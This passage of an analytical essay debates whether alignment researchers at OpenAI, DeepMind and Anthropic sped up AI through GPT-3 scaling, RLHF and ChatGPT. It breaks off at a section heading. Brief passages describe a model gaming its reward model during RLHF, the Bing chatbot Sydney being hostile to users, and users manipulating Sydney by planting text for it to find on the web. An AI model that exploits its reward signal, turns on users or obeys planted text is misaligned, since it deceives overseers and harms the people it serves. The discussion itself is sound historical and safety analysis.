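Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever were mainly responsible for GPT-1. Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, then pushed the company to scale it up to GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Richard Ngo's history *What just happened?* (2026). Around 2018, Amodei wrote a long, unreleased document arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly that simple methods would keep improving with more compute. He led an effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips.

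Amodei gave a safety reason for this. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation" about human values. He thought people could then correct the model by talking to it, which they couldn't do with a model that barely understood them. He also told her that nobody knew what AGI would look like, so OpenAI looked for systems that presented some of the same difficulties, to be better prepared for AGI itself. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

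Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher at OpenAI, agreed with him. Irving's team had been struggling to get language models to follow instructions. "Then we were like, OK, let's just make the language models stronger," he told Sebastian Mallaby.

It is less clear who disagreed. Mallaby's book counts Paul Christiano, one of OpenAI's leading safety researchers, among the supporters of aggressive scaling. But Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo believes he opposed the strategy inside the company. Ngo couldn't find any public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there. The evidence that Christiano opposed scaling is therefore mostly recollection from years later, when having opposed it looked better than it did in 2019. Ngo has no first-hand knowledge, because he worked at DeepMind at the time and didn't join OpenAI until 2021.

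Christiano later gave an argument for scaling early. If labs hold back while chips get cheaper, they build up an overhang, a stock of unused resources that could allow a sudden jump in capability. Somebody may eventually spend far more on one model and leap ahead, leaving everyone else little time to react. Christiano wrote that people who succeed in slowing scaling now should expect faster scaling later. Altman made a similar argument.

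Ngo thinks people used this reasoning too freely. People who wanted to speed up one ingredient of AI assumed that another would stay scarce enough to prevent a sudden jump. Altman had argued that faster progress would reduce the hardware overhang, so Ngo was shocked to learn that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

A reader of Ngo's essay replied that the argument is really about how fast capabilities improve once AI is nearly dangerous, when each month of safety research and politics may achieve the most. For instance, early scaling could bring that period forward by two years but lengthen it from one year to two, which might be a good trade. Anyone who defends OpenAI this way accepts that it sped AI up.

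### How long others took to match GPT-3

If nobody had copied GPT-3, OpenAI would have advanced its own position and left the rest of the field roughly where it was. The time others took depends on what counts as a match:

| Model | Developer | Time after the GPT-3 paper | Comparison with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 7 months, though DeepMind kept it secret for another year | Better |
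| PanGu-α | A Chinese team using Huawei's chips | 11 months | Up to 200 billion parameters, but trained with less compute |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 23 months | About equally good, and available to outside researchers on request |

The figures for Gopher and OPT-175B come from Rethink Priorities. Gopher matters most for the date of AGI because it shows how quickly another leading lab could reach the same level. OPT-175B matters more for how many people can experiment with such a model or misuse it.

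The Chinese developers said explicitly that they were responding to GPT-3. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) called GPT-3 "revolutionary", but noted that OpenAI allowed only limited access to it and had trained it mainly on English (92.6% of the words). They wanted to promote public research on Chinese models. They chose the same basic design after being "inspired by GPT-3" and running some experiments of their own, and they copied OpenAI's method of filtering out low-quality web pages. They trained their model on 1.1 terabytes of mostly Chinese text, using 2,048 processors.

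OpenAI had restricted access to GPT-3 partly for safety, but the restriction gave Zeng and colleagues a reason to build their own model. A lab may create more demand for copies by showing everyone a valuable system and letting few people use it than by saying nothing about the system or sharing it freely.

PanGu-α also shows why parameter counts are a bad measure of who has caught up. It had more parameters than GPT-3, but *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), a more detailed part of the same study, doesn't count it among its nine GPT-3-like models. To qualify, a model needed at least 10²³ calculations in training, about a third of what GPT-3 used.

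Meta set out to reproduce GPT-3 and did it much more cheaply. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run for Meta's model, OPT-175B, cost $1.7 million, a seventh of GPT-3's, and that Meta needed a core team of 11 people where OpenAI had needed 25. Much of the saving came from Nvidia's newer chips. Free software also helped. Meta and at least three other groups used Megatron-LM, a program Nvidia had published for training very large models. Nvidia's researchers had to work out part of it themselves because OpenAI hadn't released its own training software.

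Groups with less money found it harder to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, tried with free computing time from the cloud company CoreWeave, but only produced a model with 20 billion parameters. Cottier is 85% confident that in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, nobody publicly produced a comparable model without the involvement of an AI company with more than $10 million.

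For most groups, the main obstacle was a lack of compute, followed by a shortage of experienced people. DeepMind and Google had plenty of both, but Rethink Priorities concludes that they didn't understand how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. This is the study's most important finding for the charge against OpenAI, because OpenAI supplied that insight to the two labs best able to overtake it.

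Cottier tried to estimate how early GPT-3 was. He used three methods and then averaged the results:

| Method | When someone would have expected a model like GPT-3 | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for unusually expensive models | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| A researcher's remark that GPT-3 pushed other labs about a year ahead | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

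The weighted average is 11 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17 months. But the methods disagree by almost two years, so the average depends heavily on the weights, which Cottier chose by judgment. Doubling the weight on the first method would have added several months. He says the interval should probably be wider. His data also show that Meena, a chatbot Google announced in January 2020, used about a third as much compute as GPT-3, which is a reason to think OpenAI's lead was small.

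His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months, so the effect could have been trivial or serious. He couldn't tell whether the cause was the paper, the excitement after it or inside information that reached the labs earlier, though inside information is a good candidate in DeepMind's case.

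### Geoffrey Irving's move to DeepMind

In October 2019, seven months before the GPT-3 paper, Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind. DeepMind's most senior scientists had firm ideas about which kinds of algorithms would lead to AGI, and large language models weren't among them. Researchers there trained characters in simulated worlds, partly in the belief that an AI needed some sort of body to become generally intelligent. Ngo, who worked there, recalls that DeepMind paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2.

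Ngo quotes a passage from Mallaby's book saying that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance at DeepMind". Irving knew that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't reveal this, but he could tell his new colleagues that they needed to do better. Mallaby writes that a race had begun "without DeepMind even realizing it".

Irving also reproduced a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", to answer Hassabis, who thought language was of limited value to an AI that had no contact with the real world. Irving replied that people do have that contact, and that their writing contains much of what they have learned from it. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. DeepMind trained it for 920 hours that November and December.

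Irving told Cottier that the people who worked on Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after he joined DeepMind. They wanted to use the models for alignment schemes that relied on communication between people and AI. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", so the GPT-3 paper increased support for a project that was already under way. This weakens the case against publishing the paper, but not the case against OpenAI, because Irving had learned the importance of scale at OpenAI.

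The seven-month gap also makes DeepMind look faster than it was. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, the month Irving moved to DeepMind. If so, DeepMind finished Gopher 14 months after OpenAI finished GPT-3, and for most of that time it employed Irving, who knew roughly what OpenAI was doing. A lab that started from the published paper would probably have needed longer than seven months.

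Mallaby's account may give one person too much credit. Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder, was already sympathetic to the idea that scale might lead to AGI soon. Jan Leike, then a safety researcher there, argued in a 2019 talk that AGI might be about six years away. Google's other AI researchers were also training large language models. But Ngo's impression is that almost nobody else at DeepMind agreed with Legg and Leike, so a respected newcomer from OpenAI could plausibly have brought the decision forward by several months.

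Non-disclosure agreements do little to prevent this. Irving didn't need to reveal a method or a number, because his colleagues could infer most of what they needed to know from his confidence. Any lab whose staff can leave will spread its conclusions this way, even if it doesn't publish them. OpenAI's founders made this more likely by creating another place to work at the frontier.

### Whether OpenAI should have published

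When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version, saying it feared that people would misuse the full one. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. Many researchers thought this was too cautious, and it didn't stop others from building similar models. Graduate students at Brown University replicated GPT-2. In September 2019, Nvidia published the code for its own model, which was based heavily on GPT-2's design and had more than five times as many parameters.

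The policy analyst Toby Shevlane, whom Cottier quotes, explains that OpenAI assumed the finished models were the hardest thing for bad actors to recreate, because of the cost of compute, and that the papers contained no truly new insight. This was reasonable if the worry was spam or fake news, since a spammer needs the model itself. But some researchers who worried about AGI thought the GPT-3 paper was the dangerous part, because it showed everyone what a large amount of compute and data could achieve, and so gave rival labs a reason to spend the money.

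OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper, for about four months by Cottier's estimate, and worded it to avoid hype. Somebody at OpenAI told Shevlane that the delay was one thing the company could do about the risks of AGI, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". The same person said waiting was a strain because it would be "really costly" if another lab published first. DeepMind later held back its paper on Gopher for about nine months. Cottier thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models.

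Excitement about GPT-3 rose sharply only after OpenAI gave some outside users access to the model and they showed off the results on Twitter, not when the paper came out. If OpenAI had sold access without publishing the paper, competitors wouldn't have had the technical details, but they would still have seen that scale worked.

The scaling-laws paper is harder to defend on safety grounds, because its main use was in building better models. Ngo writes that it did a lot to make academic researchers see AGI as plausible. Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei, who all co-wrote it, later co-founded Anthropic, so critics often cite the paper as proof that Anthropic's founders cared less about slowing AI than they said.

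Ngo originally went further, writing that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even a paper that would so directly speed up AI. Two readers objected. One replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and the other had heard from "a well-placed source" that Amodei had opposed publishing it at all. Ngo retracted the claim, saying that he had no inside information and had inferred it from Amodei's position as team leader and senior author.

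The claim that Amodei tried to stop the paper rests on one anonymous source, reported second-hand, and the retraction doesn't confirm it. Ngo still found it hard to see how the paper could have come out against the team leader's wishes, and he suspected that the source was being too kind. According to the paper, Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project", which shows that he supported the research but not what he thought about publishing it. Until somebody releases OpenAI's internal discussions, critics can fairly hold him responsible for helping to produce the scaling laws, but not for insisting on publishing them.

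Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had published neither paper, another developer would have discovered the scaling laws or built a model as capable as GPT-3 about six months later, again with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Six months is short compared with the decades that some people in 2020 expected AGI to take, but long for a lab that fears losing credit for its best result. OpenAI would have had to accept that loss without knowing how far behind its rivals were.

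## Training on human feedback: safety research that made products work

GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but it often didn't do what its user wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more story assignments. A version that OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) wrote the story.

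Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers who worried about the long-term dangers of AI did much of the early work on it, and saw it as a first step towards controlling far more powerful systems. It also helped turn language models into products. If those products paid for larger models, some of these researchers also sped up AI development.

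### How RLHF works

OpenAI called the retrained models InstructGPT. It hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to sample requests. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 requests. This is supervised learning, and some chatbots get no further training.

Next, the contractors compared answers. They ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate neural network that reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score, *r*. The scores determine the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

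P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point more and to 95% if A scores three points more. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the choices the contractors made. It can't predict every choice, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward. The language model answers thousands of new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The risk is that the language model finds answers that the reward model scores highly but people would dislike. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model it had after the first step. The program tries to maximise the average of

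*r* − *β* × ln(*p*new / *p*old)

where *p*new and *p*old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to the answer, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old model gave two answers equal probability, but one scores a point higher. If *β* is 1, the best balance between score and penalty makes the better answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other. If *β* is 0.1, it makes the better answer about 22,000 times as likely, and any mistake in the reward model becomes much more serious. (Both values of *β* are invented.)

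This training made InstructGPT worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called the loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the training. Training the largest model on example answers and then on rewards took about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

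### From simulated robots to chatbots

Paul Christiano had been writing about training AI on human judgments since 2015. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered testing the idea with simulated judgments, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him to use real people. This led to a joint paper with researchers at DeepMind, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues, 2017), which used people's preferences to train AI to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Amodei and DeepMind's Shane Legg were among the co-authors. Collecting 5,000 judgments took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, although most machine learning researchers Christiano had spoken to thought human feedback was too expensive to be practical.

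*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) presented learning rewards from people as a direction for alignment research. But the researchers involved didn't think simple ratings would be enough for a very capable AI, because people can't rate work they don't understand. By 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for "scalable oversight", ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge alone. In Irving's version, two AIs debate and a person picks the winner. All three proposals needed a way to train models on human judgments, which RLHF provided.

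Applying the method to language took longer. Alec Radford helped Christiano build a prototype in 2017, but it didn't look promising enough to expand. Irving then led a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. After he left for DeepMind, Christiano's team trained models to summarise text and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it to OpenAI's own products, and that effort became InstructGPT.

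Another project was WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet. John Schulman, who had helped invent the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used, was working on it in 2021. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that Schulman's safety argument for it was roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. One former colleague says he told everyone involved at the time that Schulman's argument was bad.

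WebGPT already had a question-and-answer format and RLHF training, but its browsing was unreliable. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Irving led development of Sparrow, a chatbot that also used RLHF and later mattered for Google's Gemini models. Demis Hassabis had doubted that RLHF would work because it seemed too easy, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

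### What InstructGPT's raters preferred

The best-known result from InstructGPT is that raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT against other models of the same size:

| Opponent | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
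| GPT-3 with a prompt that helps it follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' answers | 73% |

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback," a March 2022 paper co-authored by Christiano and Leike, concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done. So eight months before ChatGPT, OpenAI's alignment researchers were publicly recommending their method partly because it gave customers a better product for less money.

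RLHF's developers had a safety reason to want it to be useful enough for companies to adopt. Companies may refuse to use a safety method that makes their products worse, so a method with a low alignment tax is more likely to spread. It is therefore hard to treat RLHF's commercial value as an unlucky side effect.

Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, objects that the hundredfold figure is probably exaggerated, because OpenAI trained the model to please the people who then judged it. Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked for this by hiring new raters who had produced no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original ones did. Separately, reward models predicted the choices of unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose choices they were trained on. But the new raters came from the same two agencies, and the requests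 came from OpenAI's own customers, many of whom were already using early versions of InstructGPT. Although the raters' preference is real, other users might not have preferred the small model to one a hundred times its size.

RLHF mostly made it easier to use abilities that GPT-3 already had, so the raters' preference for InstructGPT doesn't mean that it had more knowledge. (It did make things up less. On tasks such as summarizing, where answers should use only information in the request, its answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.) RLHF is therefore more likely to have sped up AGI indirectly, by attracting users and investors, than by making the models much more intelligent.

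The gains in safety were uneven. When users asked for respectful answers, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic ones than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when users asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first during training, so it got a more obedient model. A company selling access to a model would want that kind of obedience whether or not it cared about AI risk.

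### Christiano's defence

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* why he still stood behind his work. He thinks it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has tried the basic solutions. Without RLHF, researchers worried about its failures could only have speculated about them, and others would have had little reason to listen. Building it also taught safety researchers how to turn their ideas into working systems.

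He didn't think much time was lost as a result. He argued that imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF and that other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He said that holding back methods for making AI do what people want was like opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful. He also applied the overhang argument to RLHF.

In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had raised the pace by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is just over three days. But they cover only those three years, and ChatGPT came later. If RLHF made ChatGPT possible and ChatGPT changed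 how much companies spent on AI, most of the effect would come after that period.

### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised this problem in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that other developers would soon have done the same. Anthropic, he wrote, was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system, and its staff had largely come from OpenAI. He overlooked Sparrow, but that doesn't weaken his argument much, because Irving had brought that expertise from OpenAI too.

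Christiano replied that ChatGPT impressed people because it was easy to use, was built for conversation, and revealed progress that the public had missed. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka wasn't persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had convinced him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI.

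Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all spending on AI in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI. Since he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, his figures imply that RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

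These are guesses by two people who know the field well, and both could be badly wrong. But one of RLHF's main developers and one of its sharpest critics disagreed about a matter of weeks, though much of the later debate reads as if they had disagreed about years.

Christiano also conceded an error that weakens his case for RLHF as a first step. He had expected methods such as debate to start working in interesting ways on fairly small models, but he was off by a factor of about 100 in model size. Most of the follow-up work didn't do well even with GPT-3. He wrote that safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact. He thought the better argument for harm was that people who cared about safety had helped to train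 large language models at all.

### Would imitation have been enough?

Much of the dispute depends on how good ChatGPT would have been without RLHF. InstructGPT's raters preferred answers from the model trained with RLHF to answers from one trained by imitation 73% of the time. That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's users would have stayed away from a slightly worse chatbot.

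Ngo also cites InstructGPT against Christiano, but he mistakes the large model that lost to the 1.3-billion-parameter one for GPT-3 with supervised training. It was plain GPT-3, which had no training on example answers, so the result doesn't show that RLHF is much better than imitation.

Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suggested comparing two models that OpenAI sold in 2022: text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate answers that raters liked, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the difference was "real but modest". Another reader had found the older model's dialogue unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out. But OpenAI may have trained the two text-davinci models on different data, and because the older one also learned from human ratings, comparing them doesn't show how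 a model would perform without any human feedback.

Habryka's best example was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023, which called itself Sydney and was sometimes hostile to users. He described it as economically unviable and took it to show what happens when a company skips RLHF. Ngo repeats the example. But Habryka's account of how Microsoft trained Sydney relied on a guess by a well-informed outsider. Sydney could also search the web, so users could try to manipulate it by planting text for it to find.

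One reply to Habryka made a more general point that counts in his favour. Tests on ordinary requests measure how a model usually behaves, but a large company also has to worry about how it behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. Two models with nearly equal average scores could differ greatly in how often their failures embarrass the company. If RLHF mainly prevents such failures, Christiano's comparisons may have underestimated its commercial value.

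### Ngo's charge against three labs

In August 2026 Ngo made the accusation much broader in *What just happened?*, which argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic that "alignment research" has lost most of its meaning. Examples of this work include RLHF and WebGPT at OpenAI, and Irving's language models and Sparrow at DeepMind. In its first paper, "A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment", Anthropic set out to build an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo finds it absurd to call this tackling alignment directly, since Anthropic had to create the assistant before aligning it.

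He thinks "a prescient capabilities-maximizer" would have done mostly the same engineering. The more ambitious work on scalable oversight that was supposed to follow RLHF mostly never happened. He knows of only two serious attempts at OpenAI, and neither got far.

Ngo also answers the claim that somebody else would have built ChatGPT. In 2022 the other leading candidates were DeepMind and Anthropic, where alignment researchers were building similar chatbots and could make the same excuse. This is a real problem for anyone defending the three groups together, but it doesn't show how long a company without such researchers would have taken to build a similar chatbot.

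Ngo complains that people found clever reasons for doing what brought them money and prestige, and that their colleagues were too polite to challenge them. He includes himself in this criticism, and he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He uses "pessimization" to mean people's tendency to bring about the opposite of their stated goals. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, an earlier reply to the idea, argues that ordinary causes explain most such cases. That seems a fair warning here, because a researcher who honestly misjudged which methods would help could leave much the same record as one who rationalised.

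### The replies to Ngo

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote one of the longest replies. He agreed that many of Ngo's examples had made AI more commercially valuable, and said he would have made the same choices as Christiano. But he thinks alignment progress will inevitably have this effect, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. A chatbot that ignores instructions or invents facts is a poor product and a badly aligned system. So showing that alignment research sped AI up isn't enough to show that it was a mistake, and Marks complained that Ngo had assumed the benefits were close to zero.

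Marks listed ways things could have gone worse. Today's models could do a lot of damage and mostly don't. They often write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which lets people monitor it. They are also somewhat useful for tasks whose results are hard to check, including safety research. He also gave a scientific reason for starting with RLHF. If researchers had tried debate first and it had worked, they couldn't have told whether the debate or just the human ratings had made the difference.

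Marks works at Anthropic, so he has an obvious interest in this conclusion, although he also said that people trying to improve the world probably shouldn't spend their careers helping their favourite lab go faster. He admitted that he now publishes less of his research, partly because some of it makes models more valuable and colleagues worry about helping competitors. That is good evidence for Ngo's claim that the two kinds of work have merged. Marks drew a comparison, which Ngo liked, with engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that they also make their army more effective.

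Ngo's answer on the benefits was weaker. He agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but he credited most of that to luck and said nobody could reliably tell what would have happened otherwise. If that is true, he can't show that the benefits were small either. Another commenter similarly objected that a critic who says people misjudged a trade-off needs some idea of the size of both sides.

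Christiano, Irving, Leike and Amodei don't appear to have joined the discussion. Irving had touched on the issue in an earlier post about moving to Britain's AI Security Institute, where he wrote that safety work inside labs "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He thought the arguments for doing such work were often correct but found them uncomfortable to live with.

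A commenter pointed out to Ngo that Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI, had praised the follow-up paper on summarising text. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had expected their method to break down if optimised too hard and had measured when that happened. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

### Evidence that could settle it

Some of these disagreements are about facts that somebody could check. OpenAI could take the model behind ChatGPT, train one copy with RLHF and another only on good conversations, and give both the same interface. If ordinary users liked the copies about equally and hostile users couldn't get the second to behave much worse than the first, Christiano would be right that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success. The experiment would cost little by today's standards because the model is old.

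It is harder to establish when others would have developed RLHF. Habryka asked for examples of RLHF teams at organisations with no close ties to Christiano. If several such teams had started before ChatGPT came out, that would be strong evidence that others would have developed the method anyway. Teams that started afterwards are much weaker evidence, because they may have been copying OpenAI.

The most useful evidence of benefits would be a method that builds on RLHF and helps people catch errors they would otherwise miss, rather than just making the product more pleasant. *Safetywashing*, a study of AI safety tests, offers a related measurement, which one of its researchers described in the discussion of Ngo's essay. Scores on about half of the tests it examined rose and fell closely with general ability, including scores on tests of how well models match human preferences. A lab can improve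 its score on such a test just by building a more capable model. If Marks is right, alignment research should also improve scores on the other half.

Ngo's claim about rationalisation needs evidence of what people believed before they knew the outcome. Habryka remembers Christiano arguing, before ChatGPT, that RLHF probably wouldn't have a large commercial effect, because otherwise companies would already have been working on it. If so, Christiano made an honest mistake rather than inventing the argument afterwards. Christiano also left OpenAI in 2021 to work on theory and later founded a small research organisation, which isn't an obvious choice for someone chasing prestige. Ngo gives this move little weight because he thinks people gain less from staying at a famous lab after a few years. Habryka warned that he might be misremembering the conversations, but some of them took place online,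 where anyone can look them up.

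## ChatGPT and the reaction of its rivals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. The release is the clearest case of one AI company causing others to act, because Google reacted within weeks and several of its leaders have since described the reaction. But before ChatGPT, the largest technology companies already feared one another's AI and were spending heavily on their own, so some of what they did afterwards had other causes.

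### Microsoft's fear of Google

Hours after OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his staff, "Did we get called to participate?" He had noticed Amazon's cloud business among the donors. GeekWire, a technology news site, found the message among more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit.

Microsoft became OpenAI's main cloud provider in 2016, but its executives doubted that OpenAI's research was worth much. In 2017 they refused to supply the computing for OpenAI's Dota 2 project because of the cost, so OpenAI bought it from Google. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, said he had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

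Google's work on language models changed Scott's mind. On 12 June 2019 he sent Nadella and Bill Gates the email now known as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), which became public through the American government's antitrust case against Google (Fortune, 2024). Scott wrote that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed at games. Microsoft had then tried to copy BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. It had the template for the model, but training took about six months because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months by then, which gave it a year to put the model into its products and start on larger ones.

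BERT-like models had already raised Google Search's score on one of Microsoft's question-answering measures by ten percentage points. Scott was "very, very worried" and thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. That evening, Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and told her it explained "why I want us to do this".

This is unusually good evidence of why Microsoft invested, because Nadella gave his reason privately, at the time, to the company's finance chief. But that reason was mostly Google's lead. The investment therefore shows race dynamics between two giant companies, with Microsoft hoping to use OpenAI to catch up.

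It also suggests that Microsoft would have spent more on AI even if OpenAI had never existed. Nadella testified that Gates wanted the company to build its own AI. GeekWire reported during the 2026 trial that Scott and Hood had argued against this in a memo asking the board for the first $1 billion. Without OpenAI, Scott wrote, gaps in "experience and talent" would make an in-house programme "time-consuming and risky". So OpenAI probably saved Microsoft some time. The two companies built their first AI supercomputer within six months of the deal, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3.

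Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce resources from its own AI teams to supply some of that computing power, according to GeekWire. He also described OpenAI as a lab nobody else had been willing to fund. Microsoft, a defendant, stood to benefit from that claim, which fits poorly with Scott's worry in 2018 that a rejected OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff".

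Microsoft put another $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, but it was already preparing the investment by April 2022. In an internal email that month, reported by GeekWire, Nadella worried that OpenAI might outgrow Microsoft, much as Microsoft had once outgrown IBM. Negotiations began that summer, so ChatGPT's success can't have prompted them, though it must have made the decision easier.

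The need to secure Microsoft's next investment may even have helped lead OpenAI to build ChatGPT. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, recorded in her notes that the company's most-cited goal for 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that they needed to reach it to justify the investment. OpenAI responded by hiring more people to sell to businesses. Nobody has produced a document showing that it also built ChatGPT to meet the revenue goal, and Altman described the release as a research preview of existing technology.

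### What Google held back

Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out. LaMDA became famous in the summer of 2022, when a Google engineer wrongly claimed that it was sentient. Google's leaders have given several reasons for not releasing it.

Days after ChatGPT's launch, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. In April 2026 Pichai put more weight on safety, saying that LaMDA had still given answers that could be dangerous or inconsistent and hadn't had enough training on human feedback, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back,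 Says Sundar Pichai* (2026).

Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times in December 2022 that Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Advertising had supplied more than 80% of its revenue in 2021, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an ad. OpenAI had no such reason to wait. Google's position matches the reluctance that Gilbert described in monopolists.

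Google published the transformer design in 2017. Its co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) said in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford University, that the company "didn't take it all that seriously" and didn't invest enough in computing power. He added that Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

Brin had no obvious reason to make his own company look slow, so his account deserves more weight than the one Pichai gave in 2026, but the two mostly agree on the facts. Google was worried about giving wrong, offensive or harmful answers, about its reputation, and perhaps about its profits. None of these explanations involves a plan to slow down AGI. ChatGPT ended a delay in releasing products, a smaller effect than critics suggest when they say that OpenAI broke Google's restraint.

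The delay didn't stop Google from training larger models either. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. Brin also noted that Google had been designing its own AI chips for about 12 years. With PaLM, its own chips and some of the world's largest data centres, Google was going to keep improving its models whether or not the public could use them. But it might have spent much less on them if it had continued to think of them as a way to improve search results.

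### The "code red"

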